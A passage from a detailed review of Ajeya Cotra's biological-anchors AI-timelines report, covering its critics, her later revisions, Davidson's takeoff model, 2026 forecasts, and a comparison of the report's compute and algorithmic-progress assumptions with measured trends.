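His case for faster algorithmic progress was partly that Cotra had relied on image classifiers, while the transformer networks behind language models seemed to improve faster. He also thought she had left out the multibillion-dollar industry that makes software for AI hardware, such as compilers and programming libraries. And AI was beginning to help with its own development, for example by finding faster ways to multiply matrices.

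Hobbhahn's change to the brain comparison probably matters more than any of this. He argued that people learn inefficiently compared with computers because they can't learn in parallel and have little data, so brains may have had to be larger than a machine would need to be. He put the model's computation about 32 times lower than Cotra did. Since a smaller network also needs less data, the training requirement falls by a factor of about 500.

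In the hand calculation that gave 2043 for Cotra's medium-horizon network, substituting only Hobbhahn's brain figure moves the date to about 2035. Adding his faster algorithmic progress moves it only two more years earlier. His argument for a smaller model was also harder to test, and he noted that limited energy could have made brains very efficient, which would count against it. A reader can agree with him about algorithms without accepting the whole move to 2036.

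His only argument for a later date was slower hardware progress. He withdrew it in December 2023, after work with Epoch convinced him that he had measured chips at a numerical precision AI developers no longer normally used.

Hobbhahn also thought both versions of the model were overconfident because they treat the halving times as single fixed values. He would have preferred distributions that change over time, but the model couldn't represent them. He therefore gave a separate personal forecast with a median of about 2041 and a wider spread, which also allowed for wars, pandemics and economic crises.

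*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* mainly argues that Cotra's final distribution of dates is too narrow because she uses single projected paths. The writer called the report the most useful one yet on AI timelines, but doubted that its arguments should make anyone much more certain than before. Widening the distribution would give more probability to both the 2020s and the next century, and the criticism gives no reason to move the median in either direction.

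### The argument under Yudkowsky's essay

Karnofsky had not answered Yudkowsky's objection that the methods of 2006 could not have matched the results of 2021 with only 50 times the computation, but commenters on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* discussed it. In the highest-scoring comment, Carl Shulman, a researcher with links to both Open Philanthropy and Yudkowsky's institute, argued that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude while the labour spent on AI had grown by only a few. He thought that computing power explained more of the progress, especially since researchers had often developed new software to exploit new hardware, and that forecasters should therefore give it the most attention.

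Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, doubted that any amount of computation would let older image classifiers match modern ones, or let a chatbot in the style of ELIZA, from the 1960s, compete with GPT-3. Mark Xu answered that each algorithm has a range within which extra computation improves it, and that returns fall steeply beyond it. He thought new algorithms mainly extend this range, so old and new methods may perform similarly on small computers even though the old ones can't use large computers well.

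Christiano gave an example from chess in which the relative importance of hardware and algorithms depends on the standard of play. With modern algorithms, somebody could have won the 1995 computer championship using about 50 times less computation than the winner did. Modern hardware would have cut the cost by far more than a thousandfold, so hardware looks more important at that standard. Algorithms look more important for reaching the standard of 2015, because the old programs could hardly reach it on any computer.

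Xu's model is a good reply to Yudkowsky's objection because it explains why the methods of 2006 failed while keeping the idea that computation determines the pace of progress. Kosoy noticed that it also creates a problem for Cotra. If the methods of 2020 stop improving before they reach human level, people will switch to others, and the amount of computation the old methods needed is weak evidence of how much the new ones will need. Xu conceded that the main difficulty was the original estimate of how much computation is required, which might go wrong in the same way as a forecast based on watts.

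Other commenters disputed the essay's account of Moravec's forecast. Yudkowsky gave Moravec's date for strong AI as 2010, but Christiano read the 1988 book as predicting a transformation between 2010 and 2030. Moravec had expected a computer with humanlike power to cost $10 million by 2010 and $1,000 by 2030. Kokotajlo skimmed the book and found him predicting that machines would surpass people in every important way within 50 years, or by 2038. Yudkowsky suggested that Moravec might have revised his argument during the 1990s, but that does not explain passages from 1988. If Christiano and Kokotajlo are right, the essay's main example of a failed biological forecast had not yet failed in 2021.

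Christiano also objected to the title. He thought anyone who claims that a method never works should name the method they are comparing it with, and he believed that forecasts like Moravec's had done well compared with the alternatives.

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher who had been studying Yudkowsky's way of arguing, thought many of these critics had missed Yudkowsky's point. He took Yudkowsky to mean that evolution and human researchers search for intelligence in such different ways that we can learn little about how much computation one needs by looking at the other. Anyone who knew how to turn computation into AGI would be close to building it, so a reliable estimate could appear only shortly before AGI did. On this reading, arguments about Platt's thirty-year rule or the halving time of algorithms are irrelevant. Shimi said he was interpreting Yudkowsky and not necessarily agreeing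 with him.

Kokotajlo replied that people need a probability distribution anyway, for instance to decide whether to start a doctorate. He thought the objection was a reason to adjust Cotra's model, perhaps by adding a chance of sudden breakthroughs. Shimi answered that even if Kokotajlo replaced the anchors with another distribution, he would still have to say how he knew what AGI would require.

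Under Karnofsky's reply, Cannell thought Shimi was defending Yudkowsky's weakest point. He argued that AI researchers partly copy the brain, so their path is not independent of evolution's. He thought Yudkowsky's best point was that Cotra had given too much weight to scaling existing models, when the important advances change how performance grows with computation.

Shimi identified a real gap in several replies, since showing that computation has driven past progress does not show how much computation AGI needs. But his version of the argument rules out only a precise estimate, not the rough limits that Karnofsky was defending.

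Some reviewers commented on the essay's tone. Aryeh Englander found it so condescending that he had trouble taking the ideas as seriously as he thought he should. Kaj Sotala felt that much of the essay's force came from a character deliberately written as stupid. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that the condescension helped readers understand how Yudkowsky was thinking. These comments are evidence about why the essay persuaded fewer people than it might have, but they have little bearing on whether its argument was sound.

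### Alexander's assessment

In *Biological Anchors*, Alexander called the comments on the essay "pretty negative". The two highest-scoring comments, by Shulman and Englander, fit that description, but the next two were a neutral summary and a defence of Yudkowsky's approach to reasoning.

Alexander illustrated his own worry about the report with a Victorian scientist who wants to know when people will travel through space. The Moon travels through space, so the scientist takes its diameter as an anchor, notes that ships double in length every 18 years, and calculates that a ship as big as the Moon will exist in 2052. Alexander admitted adjusting the numbers to get that year. The scientist's mistake is to extrapolate something easy to measure when the real obstacle is not knowing how rockets work.

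He also gave Cotra's answer that somebody with unlimited computation could re-run evolution or search every possible game of Go, so learning to do these things cleverly is a kind of algorithmic progress, which her model includes. Alexander's imagined Victorian replied that one could always stand a very long ship on its end and climb it into space.

Alexander found two of Yudkowsky's arguments most persuasive: that biological anchors may be the wrong tool altogether, and that unpredictable changes of approach are more realistic than steady algorithmic progress. He thought these arguments mostly added uncertainty. He found Yudkowsky's further claim that AI would come early harder to defend, since forecasters like Moravec had erred by expecting it too soon.

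Alexander moved towards Cotra's view for two reasons. Christiano's comparisons suggested that nature usually outperforms human engineering by a limited number of orders of magnitude, although the estimates varied widely. Alexander was also impressed by Shulman's view that researchers find the right approach once they have enough computation. He jokingly concluded by awarding the report "the coveted honor" of having changed his mind by more than zero. He saw no need to work out how much more, because Cotra's date was close to what he already believed from surveys and forecasting sites.

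Alexander also tried changing the inputs. He raised the weight of the lifetime anchor, dropped the genome anchor, used Hernandez and Brown's faster algorithmic progress, assumed slower growth in hardware and the economy, and lowered the spending ceiling tenfold. The median moved only to about 2065, which he took as a sign that the changes didn't do much. But some of them made the median earlier and others made it later, and Hobbhahn got a median of 2036 by changing some of the same inputs.

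LessWrong later printed Alexander's essay in a book of its best posts. According to the site's copy of *Biological Anchors*, it served there as a shorter replacement for both Cotra's report and Yudkowsky's essay. Many later readers may therefore have learned about the dispute from a writer who thought neither side gave him much reason to change his AI timelines.

### Which way the criticisms pointed

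OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and nearly all of these judgements are older than that.

| Criticism | Date | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman, on combining the anchors | written April 2020, public September 2022 | narrower, if applied literally |
| Kokotajlo, on 10³⁵ FLOP being enough | 2021 | earlier |
| *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report*, on fixed inputs | February 2022 | wider |
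| Alexander, on changes of approach | February 2022 | wider |
| Lin, on missing architectures | written April 2022, public October 2022 | later |
| nostalgebraist, on hardware and algorithms | by September 2022 | later, if hardware stalls |
| Erdil, on evolution's luck | October 2022 | slightly later |
| Hobbhahn, on the inputs | by 15 December 2022 | earlier, with a wider spread |

Hobbhahn's post may have appeared just before or just after ChatGPT's release. Kokotajlo argued for earlier dates well over a year before the release, so he could not have been reacting to it. Lin had the same evidence as Alexander and nostalgebraist, and made the strongest case for a later date. Before ChatGPT, informed readers who agreed that Cotra's report deserved close study disagreed about whether 2050 was too early or too late.

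## How Cotra and other forecasters changed their dates

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. She explained the change in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, which she posted on August 2, almost four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

| Probability of transformative AI | Year in the 2020 report | Year in August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
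| 10% | about 2032 | about 2026 |
| 15% | about 2036 | about 2030 |
| 50% | about 2050 | about 2040 |
| 60% | about 2064 | about 2050 |

Cotra's probability that transformative AI would arrive by 2036, the year that mattered most to Open Philanthropy, rose from about 15 to about 35 per cent, which tripled the odds. She pointed out that for this change to be justified, everything she had learned and thought since 2020 would have to be three times as likely in a world where transformative AI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't.

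Cotra's new probabilities rise unevenly, by a little over 1 percentage point a year between 2026 and 2030, more than 3 points a year from then until 2040, and 1 point a year in the 2040s. When commenters noticed the slow early rise, she said she was tempted to move the year in which the probability reaches 10 per cent to 2027 or 2028. She defended the drop after 2040 by arguing that spending on training could not keep growing so fast for decades. One commenter agreed that growth would slow, but thought she would have to be very sure it would happen around 2040 to justify the drop.

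### Second thoughts and new evidence

Cotra gave seven reasons for the earlier date, roughly in order of importance. The top four came mainly from rethinking her assumptions, and she credited Shulman, Christiano, Kokotajlo and her colleague Tom Davidson with helping her on those four.

In 2020, Cotra pictured a transformative model as one that could do almost anything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought that automating most of the work of AI research would be enough. If people would need ten more years to work out how to train an AI scientist, AI systems that made the field ten times faster would cut that to one year. Automating one field should also be easier than automating all of them, so she lowered her estimate of how large the model had to be. Her forecast therefore moved ten years earlier partly because it was now for an easier achievement, although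 she expected the harder ones to follow quickly.

One commenter doubted that a shortage of human labour was holding back AI research. Progress on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, had exceeded forecasters' expectations, but it came largely from applying fairly ordinary techniques with enormous amounts of computation. The commenter therefore expected that automated researchers would still have to wait for the computers.

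Cotra also changed her mind about horizon length. She now doubted that the first transformative models would need meta-learning on long tasks, though she had seen little evidence since 2020 that such training was taking less compute. Programming suits short-horizon training because there is a lot of code to learn from, and most of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the program itself. A biology paper, by contrast, leaves out much of the thinking and experimentation that produced it.

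Cotra therefore added an anchor for a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain. Its horizon is about one subjective second, compared with a median of 32 seconds for her short-horizon anchor. Dividing the short-horizon anchor's 10³¹ FLOP by 32 gives about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP for the new one. On the trends in her 2020 report, a project could afford that much computation in about 2031, compared with about 2035 for the short-horizon anchor.

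The fourth change was that Cotra expected hardware and algorithms to improve faster than the trends her report had extended. Profitable AI would attract more money for research, and AI systems might do some of that research themselves.

The other three reasons were closer to new evidence. Deep learning had kept improving with scale, which raised her confidence only modestly because she had already given it an 80 per cent chance of working. Some benchmarks had improved faster than forecasters predicted. She had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. Correcting that alone moves the date from 2043 to late 2039 in the hand calculation for the medium-horizon network.

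Two pieces of evidence favored later dates. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper had found that a network's training data should grow in proportion to its parameters, faster than Cotra had assumed. She was also surprised that companies had not turned language models into more useful products, such as assistants that write emails and do simple shopping.

Chinchilla's more efficient way to train models makes AI arrive later only if the model has to be the size of a brain, since its parameter count is then fixed and the new rule adds data. If the level of performance is fixed instead, reaching it takes less compute and the date moves earlier. Some readers found it absurd that more efficient training should delay AI. One commenter thought the result even undermined the brain comparison, because people have so little data to learn from, a point Hobbhahn also made.

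Cotra's revision brought her date closer to her critics' dates, but her list did not include a straightforward correction to her rate of algorithmic progress, the input that Alexander later identified as her largest error. A commenter who had heard that efficiency was now doubling every year asked about this rate directly.

Cotra suspected that she might be changing her forecast too slowly, because a large revision would make her earlier judgement look worse. The earlier date had little practical effect. It did not increase funding, because Open Philanthropy already wanted to spend more on AI risk than it could find good grants for. She mainly expected to become more forceful when recruiting people.

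### Davidson's feedback loop

Davidson, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, turned Cotra's point about AI speeding up research into a full model. He published it in January 2023, but Cotra had already thanked him in her August 2022 post for his research on the subject, so at least part of the work predates ChatGPT.

*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023) kept the structure of the biological-anchors report, including an uncertain training requirement, and used it to forecast AGI. Davidson defined AGI as AI that can readily do every cognitive task as well as a human professional, where "readily" means that a company could profitably put the AI to work on a task within a year.

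He replaced Cotra's fixed growth rates with a standard economic model, in which progress depends on the money and labour put into research and each further improvement is harder to find. He also included what AI systems contribute before they reach full human ability. The key input is how much more effective compute is needed for AI that can do all cognitive tasks than for AI that can readily do 20 per cent of them, weighted by economic value. His best guess was 10,000 times as much.

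Open Philanthropy gives three years as the median time in Davidson's model between AI that could do 20 per cent of tasks in the wider economy and AI that could do all of them. That requires effective compute to grow more than twentyfold a year on average. Some of the growth comes from investors, who put more money into chips and training once AI is obviously valuable. The rest comes from AI doing research. Davidson's conservative guess was that AI would make AI research 1.3 times faster by the time it reached the 20 per cent mark, and his more aggressive guess was 1.8 times. The effect increases as AI takes over more of the work. In his simulations, automation shortened the transition by a factor of about 2.5.

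*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (Alexander 2023) quotes an example of the arithmetic. Suppose 20,000 good researchers currently double the efficiency of AI software every two years, which is 40,000 years of work. If the easy discoveries have already been made by the time AGI exists, a doubling might take 100 times as much work, or 4 million years. But a company that has just trained an AGI might have enough computers to run 100 million copies of it. If the copies could divide the work perfectly, they would finish in about two weeks, though the printed answer is about a month. In practice they would get in each other's way and have to wait for training runs and new chips, so the full model includes penalties for both.

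According to Alexander, Davidson's model gave a median date of 2043 for human-level AI. He was puzzled that this was later than Cotra's revised date of 2040, since Davidson had added something that could only make the date earlier. The difference probably comes from their estimates of the compute needed for training. Davidson used a median of 10³⁶ FLOP, ten times the figure Alexander gives for Cotra's original report, while Cotra had lowered her estimate by giving more weight to short horizons.

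Alexander also suspected that forecasters adjust their inputs until the answer matches what people around them already expect. This resembles Yudkowsky's complaint about Platt's thirty-year rule, except that the expected date had moved to the 2030s or early 2040s. The suspicion is hard to dismiss because Davidson's model has 16 main inputs and about 50 others. But Davidson published the model as an interactive website, so readers could at least see how much each choice mattered.

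In Davidson's model, a slower transition from partial to full automation makes AGI arrive earlier for a given training requirement, because AI systems start helping with research sooner. Shortening the transition by two years delays AGI by about three years.

### Three forecasters and one question

By late 2023 Cotra had a new median for a different event, the point at which AI would be able to do 99 per cent of the jobs that people could do fully remotely at the time. On 10 November she published *AI Timelines*, a written conversation with Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI, and Ege Erdil of Epoch. It gives the participants' medians for that event.

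| Forecaster | Years from November 2023 | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 4 | 2027 |
| Cotra | 13 | 2036 |
| Erdil | 40 | 2063 |

Cotra's 2036 date is for AI that can do remote jobs, while her 2040 date was for AI that transforms the economy, so the change is not simply a four-year revision. Employers might take years to use AI for those jobs even once it can do them.

Kokotajlo still considered Cotra's model, as Davidson and Epoch had extended it, the best starting point. He thought the training requirement was a few orders of magnitude lower than she did, partly because he had lost confidence in the comparison with brains, and partly because he expected a little training on long tasks to achieve a lot. He imagined 100 trillion short examples followed by at most 100 million tasks lasting a million seconds each. If the short examples last about a second, they take 10¹⁴ subjective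 seconds in total and the long tasks take at most the same, so adding the long tasks at most doubles the training compute. In Cotra's medium-horizon anchor, by contrast, a horizon of hours multiplies the compute by tens of thousands.

Cotra now largely agreed with him. In 2020 she had seen language models plus a lot of tinkering as one of several possible routes to transformative AI. She now regarded it as the default route, and called this the biggest adjustment in her forecast. She named Kokotajlo as one of a few people whose recorded views in 2020 had been more accurate than hers, both on how people would build transformative AI and on how fast the field would move. She also thought Moravec was "looking super good right now", because he had tied interesting AI to large amounts of computation.

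Cotra and Kokotajlo still differed by nine years. Cotra thought language models were too easily fooled and poor at learning new things within a conversation, and that fixing this would take larger models and more work. She had also noticed that useful products were arriving about two years later than she had imagined. Kokotajlo conceded that he had expected companies to pursue the fastest route to AGI more eagerly than they did, but thought this would delay AGI by only a few years.

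Kokotajlo and Cotra also disagreed about whether transformative AI would arrive while companies could still easily increase their spending on training. For a few years, companies could train much larger models by buying more of the chips that manufacturers already made. After that, growth would depend on building more chip factories. Kokotajlo thought transformative AI would probably arrive within those few years, but Cotra thought it would probably arrive afterwards, which gave her a much wider spread of dates.

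Erdil's median forecast was 27 years later than Cotra's, more because he had less trust in forecasts based on computation than because of any particular input. He gave a 50 per cent chance that, in 30 years, a model like Davidson's would seem to have captured most of what mattered. He said he would probably agree with Cotra if he were certain of this. If such a model was wrong, he saw no other clear route to AGI and expected a long wait.

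### From brains to task lengths

Cotra updated her forecast again in a later comment under *AI Timelines*, written around the start of 2025. She said her timelines had become substantially shorter, mainly because AI agents had improved almost twice as fast as she expected on tasks that take a person a few hours. She thought the improvement was mostly real because people were soon getting practical use from it. But she still had no AI assistant that could book her flights or restaurants, which she had expected to see before AI could handle hour-long programming tasks. She said her timelines would have been as short as Kokotajlo's if such assistants had also appeared.

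Cotra described her view as close to that of Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, who had placed himself at the geometric mean of Kokotajlo's 4 years and her earlier 13, or about 7 years. In another comment she compared her dates with Greenblatt's for a milestone well short of transformative AI, and the comparison implies a median of 2031 or 2032.

Kokotajlo's median for AGI was still 2027 then. In April 2025 he and several colleagues, including Alexander, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. By then he had left OpenAI and founded a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project.

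*AI 2027* descends from Cotra's framework through Davidson's. It projects how much computation the leading companies will have, and in its forecasts, as in Davidson's model, AI speeds up its own development. Kokotajlo had already suggested running that model with a training requirement of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶. For *AI 2027*, he and his colleagues relied largely on measurements of what AI agents could already do, and no longer derived the date from a training requirement based on the brain.

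The most important measurements came from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. METR estimates how long a task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need for it. This "time horizon" differs from Cotra's horizon length. Kokotajlo noted in early 2025 that METR's figure had reached about 40 minutes and was doubling roughly every 200 days. At that rate it would reach eight hours in about two years. He allowed about four years for AI to match a professional at a day's research or programming, and expected the growth to accelerate eventually.

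Dropping the anchors removed the part of the method that Yudkowsky had attacked most strongly. Forecasters could now compare the trend with new results every few months, which they couldn't do with an estimate of how much computation evolution had performed. But they still have to decide what length of task amounts to automating AI research, and whether success on tasks that are easy to score carries over to ordinary work.

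Others changed their dates for reasons that had little to do with brains or trends in computation. In *Updating my AI timelines*, a forecaster regarded as "a long AI timelines guy" wrote that he had substantially changed his views because he had become convinced that the barriers between language models and human-level reasoning were much weaker than he had believed.

### Forecasts in 2026

The revisions have gone in both directions. During 2025, Greenblatt moved his median for the full automation of AI research from about January 2032 to about January 2034. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) abandons an earlier expectation that progress in 2026 would be slower than in 2025, and predicts that it will be decidedly faster.

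The AI Futures Project's main milestone is now an "automated coder". In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and a colleague put the doubling time for METR's measure at 4 to 4.5 months, down from the 200 days Kokotajlo had used about a year earlier. The project told a reader that more data should usually narrow its range of dates, but that evidence against short timelines could widen it. Computation and the number of researchers will grow more slowly in later years, so any delay spreads the remaining probability over a longer period. Cotra's 2022 forecast flattened after 2040 for much the same reason.

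Forecasters outside this circle give a wide range of later dates.

| Forecasters in 2026 | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, July | "weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users, July | first general AI system | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |

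Metaculus forecasts for AGI depend on how it is defined. The median dates for the weaker and stronger systems are four years apart. About 1,800 people had forecast the weaker system and about 1,900 the stronger one.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May and published the results in June 2026 as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Its demanding definition of AGI requires a system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave only an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100. Half of that is roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050. In 2020, Cotra's model gave transformative AI a 47 per cent chance by the same year. The events differ, but the typical expert on this panel in 2026 expected AGI hardly any sooner than Cotra had expected transformative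 AI in 2020.

Cotra had noticed a similar divide in 2022. She constantly heard that her dates were too late and almost never that they were too early, although she thought most economists and machine-learning researchers would have said the opposite. People in her circle read one another's models and had often chosen careers that made more sense if AI was coming soon. Researchers elsewhere had their own reasons for caution. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, for example, told Cotra in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* that he had seen no sign that developers could make AI agents reliable just by using more computation.

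Agreement within Cotra's circle is therefore weak evidence that its dates are right. But the experts' later dates are not a neutral standard either. In another 2026 publication, the Forecasting Research Institute said recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress.

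## The report's inputs compared with what happened

Nobody can check Cotra's training requirement yet, but there are now several years of data on spending, prices and algorithms. In early 2025 John Crox published a report card on Davidson's model, comparing its growth rates with Epoch AI's measurements. Much of it also applies to Cotra's model, because Davidson kept its structure. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Davidson also used her method to estimate how much computation AGI needs.

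Crox compared Davidson's original settings with measured growth in effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. In those settings, effective compute grew about 2.5-fold a year. Crox put the measured rate at about 12-fold, with physical compute growing four- to fivefold and algorithms improving about threefold.

Alexander gave different figures in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He wrote that Cotra and Davidson had expected AI to get 3.6 times better every year, and that it got 10.7 times better. But he also explained the 10.7 as 3.6 times more computation, used 3.0 times more efficiently. The 3.6 therefore appears to be Epoch's figure for physical compute, which is based on data from 2020 to 2025 and companies' plans for the next few years. It doesn't match either forecast. Davidson's 2.5 combines about 1.9-fold growth in physical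 compute with a 1.3-fold improvement in algorithms. It applies from 2022 until about 2029, when his limit on the share of chips used for training slows the growth.

The largest training runs in 2020 used about 10²³ FLOP. On Cotra's inputs, $1 billion would buy 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, which implies that training compute would grow a little over fivefold a year. After 2025, her spending and price trends together imply growth of only 1.9-fold a year.

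| Growth per year | Cotra, after 2025 | Davidson, 2022 to about 2029 | Epoch AI's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 1.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.5 times |
| Computation per dollar | 1.3 times | just over 1 | 1.5 times since 2023 |
| Physical training compute | 1.9 times | 1.9 times | 5 times since 2020 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.4 times (medium horizon) | 1.3 times | about 3 times |
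| Effective compute | 2.6 times | 2.5 times | 11 to 15 times |

The range in the last cell comes mostly from physical compute. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* put its growth at four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, and Crox used that range. For language models since 2020, Epoch AI gives fivefold a year, with a 90 per cent interval of four to six. Alexander's figure of 3.6 is below that interval, perhaps because it includes projections of slower growth.

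### Billion-dollar training runs

Cotra's spending forecast started with a $1 billion training run in 2025. According to Crox, Epoch estimated that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, cost about $400 million to train. Cotra's figure was about 2.5 times that estimate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, and at that rate they would rise from $400 million to $1 billion in about nine months. OpenAI spent a total of about $7 billion on computation in 2024, but Cotra was forecasting only the cost of the final training run.

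Cotra's forecast was even closer when measured in FLOP. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Her inputs gave 4 × 10²⁶. Some of this accuracy came from errors that offset each other. She later found that she had underestimated how much compute a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. With that corrected, $1 billion in 2025 would have bought almost 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, several times more than Grok 4 used.

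The superforecasters of 2022 did much worse than Cotra on spending, although they had two more years of evidence. They expected it to grow by only about 9 per cent a year. They also expected the computation a dollar buys to grow by about 18 per cent a year, against the 49 per cent that Epoch has measured since 2023. They were closer than Cotra only on algorithms. Their answers had moved her model's median to about 2090, but their growth rates for spending and computation per dollar now look far too low.

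Cotra's growth rate after 2025 is harder to defend than her starting figure. Her assumed doubling every two years turns $1 billion in 2025 into $5.7 billion by 2030, whereas growth of 3.5-fold a year turns $400 million into about $210 billion. Alexander says she was "pretty close" on companies' willingness to spend, which is fair for 2025 but not for the trend she assumed afterwards, unless spending slows abruptly.

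Growth may well slow. Epoch thinks the current trends can continue through 2030, but $210 billion is near Cotra's ceiling of 1 per cent of US output, about $280 billion in that year. Crox assumed that growth in physical compute would fall from fourfold to 2.5-fold a year by 2030, because companies were unlikely to spend close to $1 trillion on data centres unless AGI seemed very near.

Chip supply is another reason to expect slower growth. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If training compute grows fivefold a year while chip sales grow 2.5-fold, the largest runs must use a growing share of the world's chips or last longer, and neither can continue indefinitely.

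### Compute per dollar and longer runs

Cotra's price trend was also slightly too pessimistic. She assumed that the computation a dollar buys would grow by 32 per cent a year, quadrupling in five years. At Epoch's rate of 49 per cent, it would grow about sevenfold in that time. But Epoch's rate covers only about three years, and the gains were uneven. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

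Companies have also trained their models for longer. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* names longer training as one cause of the growth in compute, though it gives more weight to the number of chips. Alexander says Cotra and Davidson ignored the increase in training time, which he thinks was probably a reasonable simplification.

Cotra's forecast probably did not leave out the length of the training run. She multiplied the dollars spent on the run by the FLOP each dollar buys, so a run that lasts twice as long costs twice as much, and her spending figure already includes its length. Adding a separate factor for length would count the same growth twice. A forecaster would need that factor if "spending" meant the price of a data centre, because running the data centre for twice as long would then double the computation at no extra cost.

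### How fast algorithms improved

Cotra's forecast differs most from later evidence on the years before 2025 in its rate of algorithmic progress. She expected the compute needed to train the medium-horizon network to fall 1.4-fold a year, while Epoch estimates that the compute needed for AI models generally fell about threefold a year.

She chose a slower rate than her sources suggested, but that explains only part of the gap. Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months is equivalent to a 1.7-fold improvement a year, so she would still have been well short if she had used it unchanged. Alexander's explanation is that they measured progress on an easy task, matching a 2012 image classifier. He says later research found that the apparent speed of progress differs by an order of magnitude between easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and hard ones.

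That explanation also makes it risky to treat a threefold rate as a settled correction. Epoch's researchers acknowledged they had few data points, had combined results from different tests, and could not separate better algorithms from better training data. Some critics think the researchers overestimated progress by treating improvements to existing models as if they would apply to larger new ones. Crox used 1.5-fold in his conservative scenario for this reason, but he thought the training behind OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3, might have raised the rate to tenfold or more.

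A later estimate, posted on LessWrong, put "catch-up" progress as high as 60-fold a year. This is the rate at which the computation needed to match a model falls after that model appears. A commenter objected that the result depended mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers were widely thought to have used enormous amounts of computation to make up for inefficient methods. Later developers could therefore match these models with much less computation. Without those two models, the commenter expected a rate similar to those in earlier work.

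| Estimate or assumption | Algorithmic gain per year | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Crox's conservative scenario, 2025 | 1.5 times | how much of Epoch's measured gain carries over to new models |
| Epoch's estimate, as Crox used it in 2025 | about 3 times | sparse data, and better data mixed with better algorithms |
| Crox's suggestion for reasoning models, 2025 | 10 times or more | few models to judge from |
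| Catch-up progress | up to 60 times | a few inefficient models may drive the result |

These figures partly measure different things, so averaging them would be a mistake. Cotra needed to know how fast the cost of a transformative model falls, and all four figures are indirect evidence for that. The catch-up rate is an especially poor substitute, because if algorithms had improved 60-fold a year since 2020, the medium-horizon network would have become affordable in about 2024.

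The gain from an algorithm also depends on how much computation it runs on. David Schneider-Joseph, who commented on Crox's draft, gave the example of transformers, which outperform older types of network at the scale of today's models but do worse at small scale, so someone who compared the two at small scale could conclude that there had been no progress. Adjustments that developers make for one model may also not help the next. Multiplying computation by a single number to represent algorithmic progress leaves out both effects.

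Nor are algorithms and computation independent. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a standard economic model of research, in which

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ.

*A* is the algorithmic multiplier, *E* is the computation researchers use for experiments, and β and λ are positive constants. The first term allows for new ideas becoming harder to find as *A* increases. *A* can then grow at a steady rate only if *E* also grows, and the growth rate of *A* is λ/β times that of *E*. If the growth rate of *E* halves, the growth rate of *A* eventually halves too. A threefold rate measured while computing power was expanding rapidly is therefore a poor guide to the years after that expansion slows.

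### What the corrections do to the date

Alexander described the model as crossing twelve orders of magnitude. Starting in 2020, this would take 21.6 years at a constant growth rate of 3.6-fold a year, ending in about 2042, or 11.7 years at 10.7-fold, ending in about 2032. The slower rate does not give Cotra's median of 2052 because she did not use that rate. Davidson's rate of 2.5-fold a year would take 30 years and give 2050, but its closeness to Cotra's median is largely a coincidence.

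On Cotra's inputs, effective compute grows by more than four orders of magnitude between 2020 and 2025 and then much more slowly. Limits on algorithmic gains and spending slow this growth again later. Her median comes from a distribution over many possible compute requirements, including a 10 per cent chance that none of the anchors is enough.

A fairer test corrects the hand calculation that gave 2043 for the medium-horizon network. In the table, "faster algorithms" means threefold progress every year since 2020. "Faster compute" starts in 2025 from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and a cost of $400 million, then uses Epoch's growth rates until spending reaches Cotra's ceiling. After that, spending rises with the economy.

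| Change to Cotra's inputs | Date for the medium-horizon network |
|---|---|
| None | 2043 |
| Faster algorithms, with her thousandfold limit | 2043 |
| Faster algorithms, without the limit | 2032 |
| Faster compute only | 2038 |
| Faster algorithms and compute, without the limit | 2030 |

This supports Alexander's view that algorithmic progress was the most important error, but only if Cotra's limit on total improvement is also removed. At threefold a year, the total gain since 2020 passed a thousandfold in 2026. If Epoch is right about the rate and the gains apply to transformative AI, researchers have already made all the improvement that Cotra allowed this anchor for the rest of the century.

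The corrected date depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is uncertain. With Cotra's figures for spending and prices and no limit, a 1.5-fold rate gives 2041 instead of 2032. A threefold rate until 2025 followed by a tenfold rate gives 2029.

Crox did a more complete recalculation with Davidson's model. He made two changes to the original interactive version, which gave a date of about 2040 for AI that could automate the whole economy.

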